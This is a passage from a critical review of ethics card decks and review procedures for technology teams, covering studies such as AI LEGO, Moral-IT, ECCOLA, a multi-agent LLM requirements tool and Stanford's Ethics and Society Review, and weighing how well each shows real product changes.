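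The comparison between the two versions of AI LEGO is cleaner because the developers used the same blocks for both. The personas raised the average from 3.7 to 5.6. Eight of the reviewers credited their better results mainly to the personas, and one said the personas brought up labour markets and financial effects that were not obvious. This is encouraging for decks with stakeholder cards, which also ask people to consider a product from someone else's point of view. But the personas came with reactions to the plan, which stakeholder cards do not. GPT-4 may therefore have generated some of the extra harms, and the reviewers only had to recognise them as sensible.

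Two reviewers worried about the accuracy of these simulated people. One said, "I don't know the truth or the priority" of the harms without research. Wu and colleagues agree that personas are only a starting point and cannot replace real stakeholders, particularly for problems that arise from marginalised groups' experience. A model trained on widely available text is likely to repeat common assumptions about such groups, and a team of similar people may do the same when it invents a character for a card.

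The "teams" in this study were also made up of strangers who worked in separate video sessions, and nobody had to raise a concern in front of a boss. The results are therefore more about noticing problems than about speaking up about them. Some reviewers felt that the tool would give them stronger arguments for challenging a developer, and one product manager described becoming "an active partner" instead of a passive recipient of information. A designer, however, had trouble thinking of anyone at work who would want a tool for finding faults.

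### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, affects people's decisions about ethical problems already identified for them. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas at work. Some participants were shown the code and told to consider it, while a control group was not. The code had no observed effect on their decisions.

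This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that written principles will improve software, but it does not prove that the code had no effect. If half of the 168 participants had the code, a simple comparison of averages would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations, and would often miss a smaller one. An effect that small could still matter across a whole profession, but it would be modest for a code that took years to write.

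The experiment provides limited evidence about question cards because it used written dilemmas, which already pick out the conflict, leave out irrelevant details and make it clear that a decision is needed. Question cards are mainly meant to help people reach that point, so they could be very useful and still have no effect in this experiment. In Boyd's study of datasheets, by contrast, engineers had to notice the problems themselves, and the datasheets helped them do so.

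The participants also made their own judgments from a text, without the discussion that takes place in a card session. A colleague who says "my mother would be one of those users" may change someone's mind when a paragraph about avoiding harm does not, but the experiment did not test discussion.

The result is more of a problem for cards that do little more than state a principle. If seeing a full code of ethics doesn't change developers' decisions, a card with the word "fairness" on it probably won't either. The principle cards in Judgment Call have a better chance because the player has to apply the principle to a stakeholder and a product. To test this, a team could have some groups read the principles and others write the reviews, then give all the groups the same decision.

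### Value Cards in the classroom

Shen, Deng and colleagues (2021) designed *Value Cards*, a deck to teach computer science students about the social effects of machine learning. Model cards describe how well different models perform, persona cards describe stakeholders, and checklist cards list points to consider. Students use the cards to discuss which model to choose.

An invented example based on the software for ranking job applicants shows why the choice can be difficult. Model A picks out 90% of all suitable applicants, but only 60% of those returning to work after a break. Model B picks out 85% of all suitable applicants and 80% of those returning. A recruiter might prefer A, while a person who has spent three years caring for a parent would prefer B. Students who know only the overall figures would probably choose A without realising there was anything to discuss.

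Shen and colleagues used the toolkit in a university course and tested the students before and after the activity. Afterwards, the students better understood the technical performance measures and the trade-offs between them. The activity also helped them see why different social values matter in building such systems and gave them practice negotiating between stakeholders' views.

Understanding a trade-off is a more demanding outcome than enjoying a session, and it matters to real teams. A product manager who doesn't know that a model can be accurate overall and poor for one group is unlikely to ask for figures on that group. But students' scores may rise between two tests because they have seen the questions before, or because the lesson explained the measures well and the cards added nothing. Shen and colleagues compared several variants of the toolkit, but that comparison included no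 group without it. To isolate the effect of the cards, a researcher would need a similar class that spent the same time on the same measures but discussed them without the cards.

Wu and colleagues, including Shen, later adapted a survey from the Value Cards and showed it to eight practitioners while designing AI LEGO. Four liked how straightforward and thorough it was, but two found the amount of reading discouraging. Product teams with deadlines may be less likely than students to do all the reading.

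### From a list of harms to a changed product

In these studies, participants identify threats or harms, say what they would do in a dilemma, or answer questions about a model. The studies come close to testing efficacy, meaning effects under favorable conditions, because participants had time set aside and no product to deliver. None follows a concern through to a released product. A stated decision also may not survive a real deadline, because a developer loses nothing by telling a researcher that she would delay a launch.

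Researchers have a practical reason to stop short of measuring changes in products, which are much harder to detect than differences in the number of harms found. Reviewers in the AI LEGO study found so many more harms with the full tool that 12 people were enough to detect the difference. If 5% of concerns led to a product change without a deck and 8% did with one, a researcher would need to follow about 1,050 concerns in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At ten concerns a session, that is more than 100 sessions with the deck and as many without it. The real number would be higher, because concerns from the same team tend to succeed or fail together.

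A simpler experiment could at least measure effects on the developer's next decision. In the example Wu and colleagues use to explain AI LEGO, the developer changes the dataset and the model after receiving the reviewer's concerns, but the study itself ended with the list of harms. The researchers could have given all the developers the same extra time to revise their plans, shown the list to only some of them, and asked independent raters which plans had improved. This would have required one more session with each developer and, for a clear answer, more than six developers.

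## Workshops with professional teams

Unlike the strangers who tested AI LEGO, colleagues come to a card session with a shared project and old disagreements, and sometimes with their boss. Several research groups have tried decks with people who build technology, usually for an hour or an afternoon, and recorded what participants said.

### The Responsible and Inclusive Cards

*Responsible & Inclusive Cards* (Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of a trial with professional teams. The researchers made an online deck from IBM's framework for responsible and inclusive technology and tested it with teams at a multinational company. They do not name the company, but three of the four worked at IBM.

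The deck has 106 questions in four suits: history, stakeholders, impact and outcomes, and practices and actions. The questions also fall into four phases of increasing depth. "Getting started" covers a project's aims and methods, and "information gathering" requires some knowledge of the technology's history and possible harms. "Getting specific" introduces ideas about equity and justice, and "call to action" deals with preventing or reducing harm. A team can play by suit or by phase.

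The software assigns each question to a player, who can answer it, pass or open it to everyone. In earlier workshops, the researchers had seen uncomfortable moments between managers and their staff. They hoped people would accept turns more easily from a computer than from a colleague.

Five teams, 21 people in total, each played for about 45 minutes by video call and then discussed the experience for 15 minutes. One player shared a screen and drew the cards, and the researchers mostly stayed out of the conversation. The researchers revised the deck after every workshop, so each team used a different version.

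| Version | Team | People | Cards discussed | Minutes per card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Client-focused designers, Brazil | 7 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 2 | Another client-focused team, Brazil | 4 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Project managers, United States | 3 | 4 | 11.3 |
| 4 | Senior researchers, United States | 3 | 13 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Accessibility specialists, United States | 4 | 9 | 5.0 |

Version 1 picked a player and a question at random for each draw, with repeats allowed. With seven players and eight draws, about two players on average would get no question. Version 2 picked every player once before picking anyone again. It also dropped the introductory text, because someone in the first workshop had complained that it was too long. The next team then didn't know what the game was for or whether to speak or type. They also found that some questions relied on ideas nobody had discussed yet.

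In Version 3, the researchers therefore added instructions that players could hide, and sorted the questions into suits and phases. The project managers found the screen too complicated. They also lost track of whether a question was about one tool, their whole job or the industry, so Version 4 had a box for the session's topic. The senior researchers who tried Version 4 thought "phase" meant a stage of the game rather than a stage of their project, and realised their mistake only at the sixth question.

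Version 5 changed little. Its players understood the phases, but one wondered how a blind player would know whose turn it was. Version 6 added a timer, better support for screen readers, and ways to edit, save and print cards. Two technologists with disabilities tried it in individual sessions. One, who is on the autism spectrum, skipped a card because it had two questions.

Nearly all these changes make the deck easier to use, which is sensible because a team that doesn't understand the rules will probably not get much from the questions. But because the deck kept changing, the workshops are closer to five small pilots than to one test with 21 people.

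### Ten hours of questions

The teams discussed 40 cards in total, an average of eight per session. At that rate, a team would need more than 13 sessions, or about ten hours, to finish the deck. At their own pace, the senior researchers would need about six hours and the project managers about 20.

The order of the cards makes this problem worse. The three teams that played with phases spent most of their time on "getting started". None of the five teams reached the questions about a project's political and legal implications, or about how to involve people it might harm. A team can skip ahead, but some later questions assume it has already worked out the project's likely effects.

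Elsayed-Ali and colleagues have since made a shorter "core deck". One of the project managers proposed a "lightning round" for planning meetings, in which three people would answer ten cards in half an hour, nearly four times as fast as the manager's own team had just played.

Participants may have covered only four cards in 45 minutes because they had a lot to say, so the slow pace doesn't necessarily mean the session went badly. One of the project managers remarked that an ordinary meeting leaves little room to discuss ethics. But a team with only an hour needs someone to choose the few questions most worth asking, and the deck's designers are probably better placed to do this than a busy manager.

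### What the teams planned to change

Participants in every workshop identified gaps in their work, and some proposed specific improvements. The first team realised that some clients could not understand its English slides, and one member said they would translate them. The team also realised that material on other websites needed to be made accessible to people who use sign language.

The accessibility specialists thought of adding a field to their system where users could agree to a follow-up conversation. They also noticed that their website sent people to other pages that might send them straight back. A deaf person could be given a phone number, or a blind person could be shown an image with no description. The team agreed to raise this with the larger group and work on a fix.

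These results are better than a general promise to think about inclusion because someone could check each one. However, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues did not follow up with the teams, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the discussions led to any changes.

The tool had nowhere to record answers, which also made the plans easy to lose. The researchers had left out a space for notes because of concerns about privacy and confidential information, although many teams wanted one. In a later guide, they advised teams to keep notes in a shared workspace. Doteveryone's method, by contrast, ends with a written log and a person responsible for each task.

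Some problems that came up were beyond a team's control. In the first workshop, participants said developers had no time to learn things they had set aside to study, and had to leave out much of a product's complexity to deliver it on schedule. The researchers accept that a team may become more aware of such problems without being able to act on them.

They also conclude that automatic turn-taking reduced differences in power, at least during the session. Their best evidence comes from the first workshop, where interns played with senior staff and one participant said the game made it "possible for everyone to talk". That team used the version that shared turns unevenly, so a random draw may be enough to stop senior people from always going first. But the researchers did not report how long each person spoke or compare the session with an ordinary meeting. They collected opinions in a group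 discussion, where an intern who had felt unable to speak was unlikely to say so.

### The Moral-IT deck

*The Moral-IT Deck* (Urquhart and Craigon, 2021) combines cards with a board for turning the discussion into a plan. The 52 cards look like ordinary playing cards, with suits for security, ethics, privacy and law. Most have a principle and an open question about "your technology". The aces have more provocative questions, such as "What's the most embarrassing thing about your technology?"

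The group fills in the board, which the researchers call an impact assessment board, from top to bottom:

1. Write down the technology and its main ethical risk.
2. Choose about five cards related to that risk, rank them by importance and note the reasons.
3. Under each card, add other cards or notes for safeguards that could reduce the risk, again with reasons.
4. List the legal, organisational, social or technical obstacles to each safeguard.
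5. Discuss the result.

On the board, the invented team with the software for ranking job applicants could name unfair rejection as the main risk and rank the card "Overt Bias and Prejudice" highest. It could then choose "Meaningful Transparency" as a safeguard and suggest that employers tell applicants about the software. Under obstacles, someone might write that employers are the paying customers and may refuse. This idea never came up in the team's round of Judgment Call because no player drew the right pair of cards, whereas with the board the team can choose any cards.

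The row for obstacles is useful because plans often fail at a point that everyone in the room could have predicted. But the board has no place for a deadline or the name of the person who will deal with the obstacle. It also covers only one main risk at a time, and the workshops lasted two and a half hours on average.

Twenty people took part in five workshops. Sixteen were academics, in four groups that were developing technology for research. The other four worked in industry, for at least three different organisations, and agreed when they arrived to discuss tracking drivers for car insurance. So although the participants were experienced, none of the groups was a company team working on its own product.

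### Sorting, anchoring and equal participation

Group members usually split the deck, and each person sorted their share into relevant and irrelevant cards. The group then argued about which five to keep. Some groups compared two cards at a time and kept the better one. Others put related cards together, such as liability, criminality and duty of care, and treated them as a single risk. The sorting helped people who had at first found 52 principles too many to think about.

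Urquhart and Craigon found that this process let everyone take part, whatever their expertise or seniority. They argue convincingly that nobody could control the whole discussion because each person held cards the others had not seen and had to explain them. When one member of the industry group argued that bias mattered more than autonomy, another conceded with "I think she's trumped us". The cards also made it somewhat safer to criticise, because people could present a criticism as an answer to a card's question.

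The evidence that the cards made participation more equal is weaker than the explanation of how they could. One of the five groups had only two people. Urquhart and Craigon were also there to help with the discussion, and a good facilitator can draw out quiet people without cards.

They also describe the cards as "anchors", or fixed points that keep a discussion from drifting. For example, the general question on the card "Privacy in Public" led three groups to different problems, each specific to the group's own technology. One group considered how to get consent from passers-by who appear in recordings. Another worried about misuse of drivers' data, and a third about a digital gift that might play an embarrassing song when someone opened it in public.

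Participants also relied on reference points that Urquhart and Craigon consider inappropriate, such as the behaviour of well-known companies. One group compared itself with Amazon and joked about promising people, "Scout's honour", that it stored nothing. These comparisons came up during the card sessions, so the cards supplemented such habits but did not replace them.

Cards that anchor a discussion might also limit it to the topics they cover, a form of discursive closure. The workshops give some reason to think this need not happen. A few participants looked for a card on consent or the misuse of data, found none, and told the researchers. However, both subjects are familiar, and the participants could have missed a less obvious omission.

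The main example of a possible effect on design comes from a group working on a camera system that detects people's emotions. The group wanted to show users how little data the system kept, and considered pictures of a liquid filling and emptying. They then asked whether such a picture would explain the system or mislead people, but did not reach an answer. Urquhart and Craigon think the group would probably not have considered this question without the cards and the board. They may be right, but the group was already concerned about users' trust, and no similar group tried the same problem without cards.

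The industry group started from what the law allows. Its members feared that a less scrupulous competitor could undercut a company that spent money on ethics, a problem that mattered less to the academics. Getting a finance department to approve a safeguard may be much harder than it looks from a university.

### Data-protection cards, turned over last

Urquhart had earlier worked on a deck of cards about European data-protection law. *Playing the Legal Card* (Luger, Urquhart and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of the deck with 21 designers. The participants ranged from a first-year trainee to people with well over ten years' experience, and included programmers and system architects. In four workshops, they spent 30 minutes designing imaginary products using the 35-card deck.

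In this study, each group began with a card describing a system, turned over a card for its users after five minutes, and then turned over cards for constraints such as low cost. The regulation cards came last, halfway through the session, so the researchers could see what each group had thought of before the law came up.

Three of the four groups considered how to protect users' data from the beginning. The fourth group, mostly system architects, was designing a car that takes over from bad drivers and had drawn former offenders as its users. They had decided to store data in the car, largely so that the company would not have to hand it to the police, but they did not discuss users' consent until the card for it appeared. They then proposed projecting the terms on the windscreen and treating starting the car as agreement. After more discussion, they laughed at themselves for reinventing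 terms and conditions.

This is fairly good evidence that a card can prompt a group to discuss a subject it has overlooked, because the gap was visible before the card appeared. The other groups show that the same card may add much less when people have already thought about the subject, though Luger and colleagues report that everyone learned something new about data protection. The architects were also less convinced by the cards than other participants and wanted more detail before using them. If a company lets teams decide whether to use a deck, some of the teams that would benefit most may therefore choose not to.

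Cards about other subjects changed the designs too. One group had imagined a health monitor in the bloodstream that sent all its data to satellites. After drawing "low cost" and "minimal distraction", the group settled for a device closer to an ordinary fitness tracker, which stored the data itself. The regulation cards then caused much less trouble, so the limited budget had some of the same effect as a privacy rule.

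The user cards also led some groups to stereotype the people they were designing for. A group designing for people over 65 assumed they would be frail, forgetful and easily confused, and the architects assumed that former offenders would reoffend. A design based on such assumptions could treat a capable 70-year-old like a patient. The group designing for women of all cultures and faiths had some relevant experience, as one member used their own cultural background to explain how husbands in repressive societies could use a health monitor to control their wives.

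### Trials with students and academics

Two newer decks have no published trials with company teams yet. In *Anti-Heroes*, Mehta, Chivukula and colleagues (2024) tested one of these decks with 12 graduate design students in four one-hour sessions. Each of the 12 main cards has a manipulative role, such as the "Trap-Setter", on one side and a role that respects users on the other. Three more cards have questions for different ways of playing.

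The students brought their own design projects, and one realised they had been using some of these tricks for a while and asked, "Am I actually doing something wrong?" Most decks seem to produce less personal reactions. But participants often found the manipulative side "shiny" and more attractive, partly because of its bright colours and partly because its ideas were good for business. Mehta and colleagues recognise that the deck could therefore have the opposite of its intended effect. For example, a product manager with a sales target might use it to find manipulative techniques.

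In *Tech Footprint Toolkit* (Colombo, Zhu and Pietrzykowski, 2026), designers look at examples of harm, rate their own product and then plan improvements. The ratings cover eight areas of life, from the body to the structure of society, and draw on 19 values. Designers rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with statements such as "The solution prevents bodily fatigue, strain, or discomfort". The toolkit averages the ratings in each area and draws the results as a "footprint".

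Twelve scholars assessed an early version of the toolkit, two groups of design students tried the next one, and four academics with experience in healthcare technology discussed a digital prototype. The four academics liked the step from ratings to design changes, but were unsure whether the toolkit was meant to measure a product's effects or start a conversation about them, since designers have to estimate the effects themselves.

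Averages can also hide a serious problem. If a team gives seven statements a 4 and the eighth a 1, the area scores 3.6, which is above neutral even if the eighth statement concerns injuries. Colombo and colleagues are considering alternatives to numerical scores. They also warn against using the toolkit as a checklist or for ethics-washing, which means making a product look more ethical than it is. Ethics-washing is a real risk because the current version produces reports that a company can show to others.

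### What the workshops have in common

| Deck | Participants | What they worked on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible and Inclusive Cards | 21 employees of one company | Their own work |
| Moral-IT | 16 academics and 4 people from industry | Research projects and, in one group, car insurance |
| Data-protection cards | 21 designers | Imaginary products |
| Anti-Heroes | 12 graduate students | Their own design projects |
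| Tech Footprint Toolkit (digital prototype) | 4 academics | A demonstration of the toolkit |

In all the studies, people with a deck talked about ethics or law in some detail, and most of them liked doing so. Participants also tended to want more guidance than the designers had first provided. Several who played with the Responsible and Inclusive Cards or the data-protection cards asked for definitions or legal details, while others valued vague questions because they led to broader discussions. A facilitator who knows the subject can satisfy both groups, but this makes the deck more expensive to use.

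None of the studies had a control group, so some of the good ideas may have come from spending an hour on ethics while researchers listened, rather than from the cards. Luger and colleagues came closest to isolating the cards' effect by turning over the regulation cards last. They could have gone further by giving some groups, at that point, a card that said only "What have you missed?" If the architects had then thought of consent, the interruption would have mattered more than the card's legal content.

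The people who made each deck also ran its evaluation, as is common in this field, and their presence may have affected what participants said. It is awkward to tell people that a game they spent months designing was not worth playing, especially if they are colleagues. Participants did criticise the instructions, the screen layout and the number of cards, so they were not simply being polite, but such details are easier to criticise than the exercise as a whole.

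Another reason praise after a session is weak evidence is that people give it readily. One designer whom Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues surveyed called their cards "a powerful shared language tool" after only watching a video about them.

Using volunteers probably makes the results look better too. Elsayed-Ali and colleagues recruited teams through people they could easily reach and a call for volunteers on the company's messaging system. Their most detailed list of improvements came from the accessibility specialists, whose job was already to notice when a website fails a deaf or blind person. A team that had never considered the subject might have found less to fix, or more, but would also be less likely to volunteer.

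So much work has produced little evidence of changed products because the researchers mostly wanted to improve their decks. In the distinction Berman and colleagues draw, they were studying usability rather than effectiveness. For that purpose, watching a player misunderstand "phase" is more useful than a report from three months later. But with little effort, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues could have written to each team after three months to ask whether the slides had been translated and whether the website still sent people in circles. Five replies would have shown whether anything had changed, though they would not have proved that the cards were the cause.

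## Questions built into project procedures

Following up on a session is easier when the questions are built into a project's procedures. Students may have to answer them for an assignment, software teams in every development cycle, or scientists before a university releases a grant. These procedures produce documents that someone can later compare with what the team did.

### RESOLVEDD

RESOLVEDD is a nine-step procedure from business ethics, with one step for each letter of its name. The user reviews the case, estimates what the ethical problem is and lists possible solutions. For each solution, the user sets out the probable outcomes, the likely impact on people's lives, and the values it would uphold or violate. The user then evaluates the solutions, decides on one and defends it against objections. Raymond Pfeiffer and Ralph Forsberg published the procedure in 1993 to teach practical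 ethics to undergraduates. It doesn't depend on any particular ethical theory, so users can apply their own values.

RESOLVEDD ends with a decision and the reasons for it, whereas a card session often ends with a list of concerns. With RESOLVEDD, the team in the invented round of Judgment Call would have had to decide what to do about over-reliance after listing it as a concern. It might have had to choose between showing recruiters a random sample of lower-ranked applicants and leaving the product unchanged, and then defend its choice.

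Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design*, report a trial at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland. Five teams of four or five undergraduates each developed a concept and prototype for a futuristic product, and the course required them to use RESOLVEDD, an ethical tool, while doing so. All five teams were critical of it. They had never used such a tool before and cared more about whether their product would be useful and viable.

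The requirement still had an effect. The teams wrote down their decisions and the reasons for them, though they doubted that anyone would benefit from the documents. They also discussed ethical issues in their own projects, and the researchers concluded that the tool had increased their sense of responsibility. The tool did less for accountability. Some students passed the responsibility on to the end user, and some argued that nobody had to answer for a mere prototype, an argument a company could also make about a trial version of its software.

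Vakkuri and colleagues distinguish affective commitment, when people believe in what they are doing, from normative commitment, when they feel obliged to do it. The students felt obliged to use RESOLVEDD, and their commitment disappeared once the obligation ended. The researchers give no figures for this decline, and no team worked without the tool, so it is hard to say how much of the discussion would have happened anyway.

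They defend the use of students by citing research that found only minor differences between students and professionals, but that research concerned judgments about how long software projects take. A student may judge a schedule as well as a professional does and still react differently to an ethics requirement, because no customer is waiting for the student's prototype.

### ECCOLA

The same researchers next made a deck of 21 cards for AI projects, which they hoped would suit developers better. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2020) covers eight themes: analysis, transparency, data, agency and oversight, safety and security, fairness, wellbeing, and accountability. Most of the content comes from guidelines by the engineers' association IEEE and an expert group of the European Union. Each card has an explanation of why an issue matters, suggestions for action and a practical example,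 with half the card left blank for notes. For example, the card on communication includes the question "Do you collect user feedback?" and a follow-up about how the team uses that feedback to change the system.

Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues (2021), in *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA*, outline how a team uses the deck in a sprint, a short development cycle. At the start, the team chooses the cards relevant to the coming work and writes down why. It returns to the cards during the work and records what it has done about each one. At the end, the team checks whether it took the actions it had planned, then chooses cards for the next sprint.

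This routine gives a team regular chances to notice promises it has not kept, which a single workshop cannot do. But a team that chooses its own cards can also avoid an awkward one every sprint. In one trial, the team averaged about six cards per sprint. At that rate, it would need at least four sprints to get through the deck, even without repeating a card.

The largest test took place in early 2019, when 27 student teams were developing ideas for autonomous shipping. Each team received a printed deck. After a week, the researchers collected the cards, read the notes on them and revised the deck, and the teams then tried two more versions. The notes showed that the teams had analysed ethical issues and changed their ideas as a result. Notes written during the work are better evidence than opinions collected afterwards. However, Vakkuri and colleagues don't report how many teams changed their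 ideas or what they changed, and most of the ideas never had to become working products.

Early versions of the deck came with instructions to use the cards in a set order, which the students found cumbersome. They ignored the instructions and picked out individual cards, so the researchers redesigned the deck to be used that way. The researchers also removed the academic references, since no team reported using them.

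The later tests were much smaller. Two members of a blockchain project used an adapted deck alongside Scrum, a common form of agile development, and could ask one of the researchers for help. At a conference workshop, eight researchers used the cards to plan either a drone for farmers or a system to evaluate immigration applications, while a person playing the customer added requirements after every round. Of these tests, only the blockchain project took place in ordinary development work. The published results are mostly about improvements to the deck.

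Vakkuri and colleagues claim only that ECCOLA raises awareness and leaves a record of how a team made its decisions. They think a measurable effect is hard to prove because there is no benchmark for when an AI system is ethical enough. Even without one, researchers could count how many planned features a team changed after using the cards.

Later claims go further than the evidence. Antikainen and colleagues, two of whom helped design the deck, credit ECCOLA with a finding from the trial of RESOLVEDD, that the mere presence of an ethical tool makes people more responsible. They add that the effect occurs even when nobody enforces the method, but the course had required the students to use RESOLVEDD, and their commitment ended when the requirement did. In *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021), Agbese, Alanen and colleagues, a group that includes many of the same people,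 acknowledged that nobody had analysed ECCOLA beyond its own development and validation. They compared the cards with established governance practices and found gaps in how the method handles data and information management.

Antikainen and colleagues also propose a way to involve people with more authority than the developers. Everyone with an interest in the product, including compliance and risk management staff, distributes 21 tokens among the 21 cards. The totals set the project's priorities, and the group distributes the tokens again if, for example, a new law comes into force. This could make it easier to schedule time for a concern, since the people who control the schedule helped choose it. However, the method has the same weakness as dot voting, and the researchers present it as a concept that still needs testing.

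### Ethical user stories for a port terminal

ECCOLA is also meant to help product managers write user stories, the short statements that developers use to plan their work. A story usually has the form "As a [user], I want to [capability], so that [benefit]", followed by an acceptance criterion, a condition for deciding whether the work is finished. The invented team with the software for ranking job applicants could write, "As an applicant returning to work, I want the software to ignore the gap in my employment, so that employers judge me on my experience." The criterion might be that closing the gaps in 500 old CVs moves no applicant by more than five places in the ranking. A developer can test this more easily than a note with only the word "fairness" on it.

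Halme, Agbese and colleagues (2021), in *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories*, used the method in a project on digital port terminals with ten industrial partners and five research institutes. For the part about passengers, the partners chose five cards: traceability, privacy and data, system security, system safety, and auditability. They discussed each card for about ten minutes in small, facilitated groups at an online workshop, which produced 193 notes. A team of mostly doctoral students then turned the usable notes into 125 user stories. Half of the team had no work experience in software development, and some found it difficult to write about a terminal they didn't know.

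One note was a passenger's question about why the terminal needed personal data. The story based on it includes the words "I want to know what data is collected of me and why". Its acceptance criterion is that the terminal should prepare a detailed document on its use of data and give it to customers on request. This criterion is easy to check, but the terminal could meet it even if hardly anyone requested the document.

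Some of the other stories show how a prompt can go wrong. The traceability card belongs to the transparency theme, where the word normally refers to tracing how a system works and reaches its decisions. One workshop note applied it instead to the people and vehicles in the terminal, which led to a story about a security officer who wants AI to find a particular face so that staff can stop the person. The criterion describes a system that can search video surveillance for someone's photo. Such a system may have legitimate uses, but the ethics exercise produced a request for face tracking with no criterion for who may use it or when.

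Other stories have little to do with ethics, such as one about displaying loading times so that staff get fewer questions. The total of 125 is therefore a better measure of how much the process produces than of its value. One of the writers found it easier to think of the task as writing plain user stories, which may explain why some of these were included.

Halme and colleagues do not report that the partners built anything from the stories. They left the partners to validate the stories, so some of the writers felt that the process was unfinished. The project's documentation covers the first three of the five steps from noticing a concern to changing a product very well, but omits the last two. The next section looks more closely at those later steps, using the backlog of a city government team.

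### Requirements from language models

The port project needed a workshop, facilitators and a team of writers. In *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) tried to produce a first draft of such requirements in minutes. Their system, MALEA, assigns different roles to four instances of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. A "requirements engineer" writes user stories from a description of the product, a "quality assurance" agent checks for vague wording, and an "ethics advocate" checks for problems with transparency, fairness and data. After at most two rounds of criticism, a "documentation assistant" outputs the final list.

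The researchers tested MALEA on two products, a tool to detect fake reviews in Arabic and an app to translate Saudi Sign Language into text. For comparison, they used 12 of the ECCOLA cards to interview one person who had worked on each product. Each interview lasted about half an hour. They also gave the same task to a single instance of the model with one prompt.

| | Fake reviews | Sign language |
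| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements from the interview | 8 | 13 |
| Of these, covered by the single prompt | 6 | 8 |
| Of these, covered by MALEA | 7 | 7 |
| Relevant extras from the single prompt only | 4 | 1 |
| Relevant extras from MALEA only | 4 | 12 |

Each method covered 14 of the 21 requirements from the interviews, or two-thirds, so the four agents were no better than the single prompt at reproducing what a person had thought of. The paper's conclusion gives overall figures of 81% for MALEA and 75% for the single prompt, which do not follow from these results.

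MALEA's advantage was in adding requirements. It produced 16 relevant ones that neither the interviewee nor the single prompt had suggested, compared with five for the single prompt. Its requirements also tended to be more specific. One set a 72-hour limit for responding to people who appeal because the software has wrongly flagged their review as fake. Where MALEA lacked a figure, it sometimes left a placeholder for a person to fill in, so the team would at least have to discuss the number. But Yamani and colleagues judged the additions' relevance themselves, and a half-hour interview with one person is a low standard for comparison.

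The omissions are more worrying. For the sign language app, neither method produced a suggestion that everyone taking part in data collection sign a consent form. The single prompt did lead to a suggestion to include women in hijabs and niqabs in the training videos, but not consistently when the researchers repeated it. A team that ran the model once could miss something important and have no way to know.

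Gemini 1.5 Flash is a small, old model, so current models would probably miss less. But even a complete list would mainly help teams notice and record concerns. Unlike the engineer's concern about career gaps in the invented round, a requirement generated by software starts with no one on the team supporting it, so someone would have to care enough to adopt it. Yamani and colleagues see this danger too, and warn that organisations might generate ethics requirements just to satisfy a regulator or impress customers.

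### Ethics review before a grant

The Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University gives people outside the team the power to hold up a project, because researchers do not receive their grant until they have completed the review. None of the tools so far did this for professional projects. American universities already have boards that protect people who take part in research, but under federal rules these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A new AI method that needs no human participants may get no ethical review.

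Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year of the review, which began in 2020 with a grant programme for AI research. It works as follows:

1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant application, usually one page or a little more. They describe the risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
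2. The funding programme chooses the proposals it would like to support and sends them to a panel of professors from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, comment on it and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most difficult cases.
4. The panel approves some proposals straight away and asks other researchers to respond to its comments. It can recommend rejection, but the funding programme makes the final decision.

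The organisers added the part about principles and design after many researchers answered a simpler question by naming a risk and then arguing that it was unlikely. Makers of card decks could learn from this, since a team that only has to list possible harms can easily do the same.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It asked for a response on all six large grants and ten of the 35 smaller seed grants, or 16 proposals (39%) in total. Three of the seed grants needed more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 projects.

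The panel raised at least one new ethical issue for 26 of the 35 seed-grant projects, even though the researchers had known that a panel would read their statements. One recalled sitting down with colleagues for two hours, "coming up with bad ways of using this technology", to avoid embarrassment. A software team that discusses a card deck on its own probably misses at least as much.

One of the large projects was developing AI tutors. The panel worried that a system rewarded for keeping students enrolled would concentrate on those who were likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers replied that solving this problem was one of their aims, and promised to work with experts on educational equity. They also committed to designing the system for use with a teacher in the room, which makes it harder to use in place of one.

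In another project, researchers wanted to measure stress at work without attaching anything to the body. They recognised that an oppressive employer might misuse the technology, but wrote only that they would take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting, the researchers explained how they would protect their own data, but did not address what might happen once a company sold the product. The panel finally accepted a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This safeguard is much weaker than the one in the tutoring project, because an employer can buy the sensor without reading the papers.

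### What the funded researchers reported

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of these researchers, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, rising to 67% among those whom the panel had asked for a response. All were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those whose projects had passed without the panel asking for a response would do so only if the funder required it. The sample was small, and Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the 58% figure. The survey also left out the six large grants, all of which had received requests from the panel.

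The interviews clarify what "influenced" meant. Only four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and two of these changes were significant. One team was considering making privacy its main research question, with buildings as just one application. Another researcher had changed how the project involved local experts. Six more expected the review to shape their work but were too early in their projects to say how. Five reported no changes, and one could no longer make any because data collection was over.

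More than half of the people surveyed felt that the review had influenced their design, but only a quarter of those interviewed could point to a result. Some of the others may have made changes later. People may also describe a useful conversation as an influence on their design even when the design stays the same. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that a few people had applied for the grants because of the review, and that they have no information about the researchers' attitudes beforehand.

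The main complaint was that the questions were too vague. One engineer summed up the prompt as "what do you think is wrong?" and wanted specific questions, for example about discrimination. The organisers have since added common concerns and questions to the template, such as whose interests the project excludes and what could happen if the tool malfunctions.

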